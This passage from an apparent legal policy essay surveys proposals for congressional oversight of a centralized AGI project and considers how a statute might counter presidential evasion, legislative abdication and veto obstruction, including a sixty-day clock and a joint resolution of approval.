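*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding power over key decisions, particularly whether to train a new model or expand a system's permissions. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Tying approval to specific steps partly answers Patel's objection that AI systems have no clear starting point. The board would also move these decisions from elected members to appointed experts, which members who fear blame might welcome.

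*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for" the concentration of power that superintelligence would bring. It calls for robust oversight but weighs it against the need for speed, because it considers Chinese laboratories serious contenders. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo program as a model because it involved the whole society. A more public project would at least make it harder for members of Congress to say they had not known about it.

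Deeks proposes a law modeled on the one for covert action. As Patel describes it, the law would restrict high-risk uses of AI, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require notice of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution does. It would also create a Joint Committee on AI, which Deeks wants to have a permanent expert staff. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also proposes a framework for notifying legislators. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action* calls for a joint committee to deal with AI systems that automate AI research.

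Most of these ideas would give Congress more information, which helps if members want to decide but can't find out enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI tools could help congressional staff work through complicated agency records, but concedes that no tool can make legislators oversee agencies they would rather blame for unpopular outcomes.

### What each explanation implies for a statute

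If evasion is the main danger, the law should leave the president little to interpret. It could list the acts that start the sixty-day clock, such as using the system to build its successor, giving another agency access to it, or connecting it to an outside network. An upgrade would not restart the clock. An auditor inside the project would certify the start date and send it directly to the committees. Technical staff working for Congress would see the test results and question the engineers.

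Those rules would do little if Congress preferred not to know. To prevent abdication, the law has to attach consequences to not voting. A lapse after sixty days already does this for the project's supporters, who lose the system if they do nothing. The law would also have to bar postponements and extensions hidden in other bills, and require the chambers to publish each member's vote once secrecy ended. John Hart Ely's proposal to let a judge start the deadline had the same purpose.

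Forcing a vote could backfire, since approval might encourage the president to take bigger risks, as in Hulme's model of war. The votes of 2001 and 2008 suggest that members voting in an emergency will probably approve a broad measure. Congress could reduce that danger by deciding beforehand which safety tests a system must pass, so that the urgent vote would be only on whether it had passed them. Posner and Vermeule would expect Congress to neglect this until a crisis, and they cite the War Powers Resolution as a law that Congress lacked the will to enforce.

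To overcome structural obstruction, Congress needs a way around the veto. The bank rescue is a poor model because Congress could block the second half of the $700 billion only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. An AGI law should forbid deployment until Congress passes a joint resolution of *approval*, so that a majority in either chamber could block deployment by withholding approval. This would be consistent with *Chadha*. The law could also fund the project in short installments, each requiring a new appropriation.

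This gives the opposition a great deal of power. A party that controlled one chamber could block a useful system to embarrass the president, or demand something unrelated in return for approving it. The president would also have to sign the law, unless Congress overrode his veto. He might be more willing to sign if it took effect only under his successor.

Prior approval is the only one of these remedies that also deals with irreversible deployment, but it would still depend on the president accepting that he needed it. If he claimed that the Constitution let him deploy a military system without a statute authorizing it, Congress might have only days to decide whether to enforce its own law.
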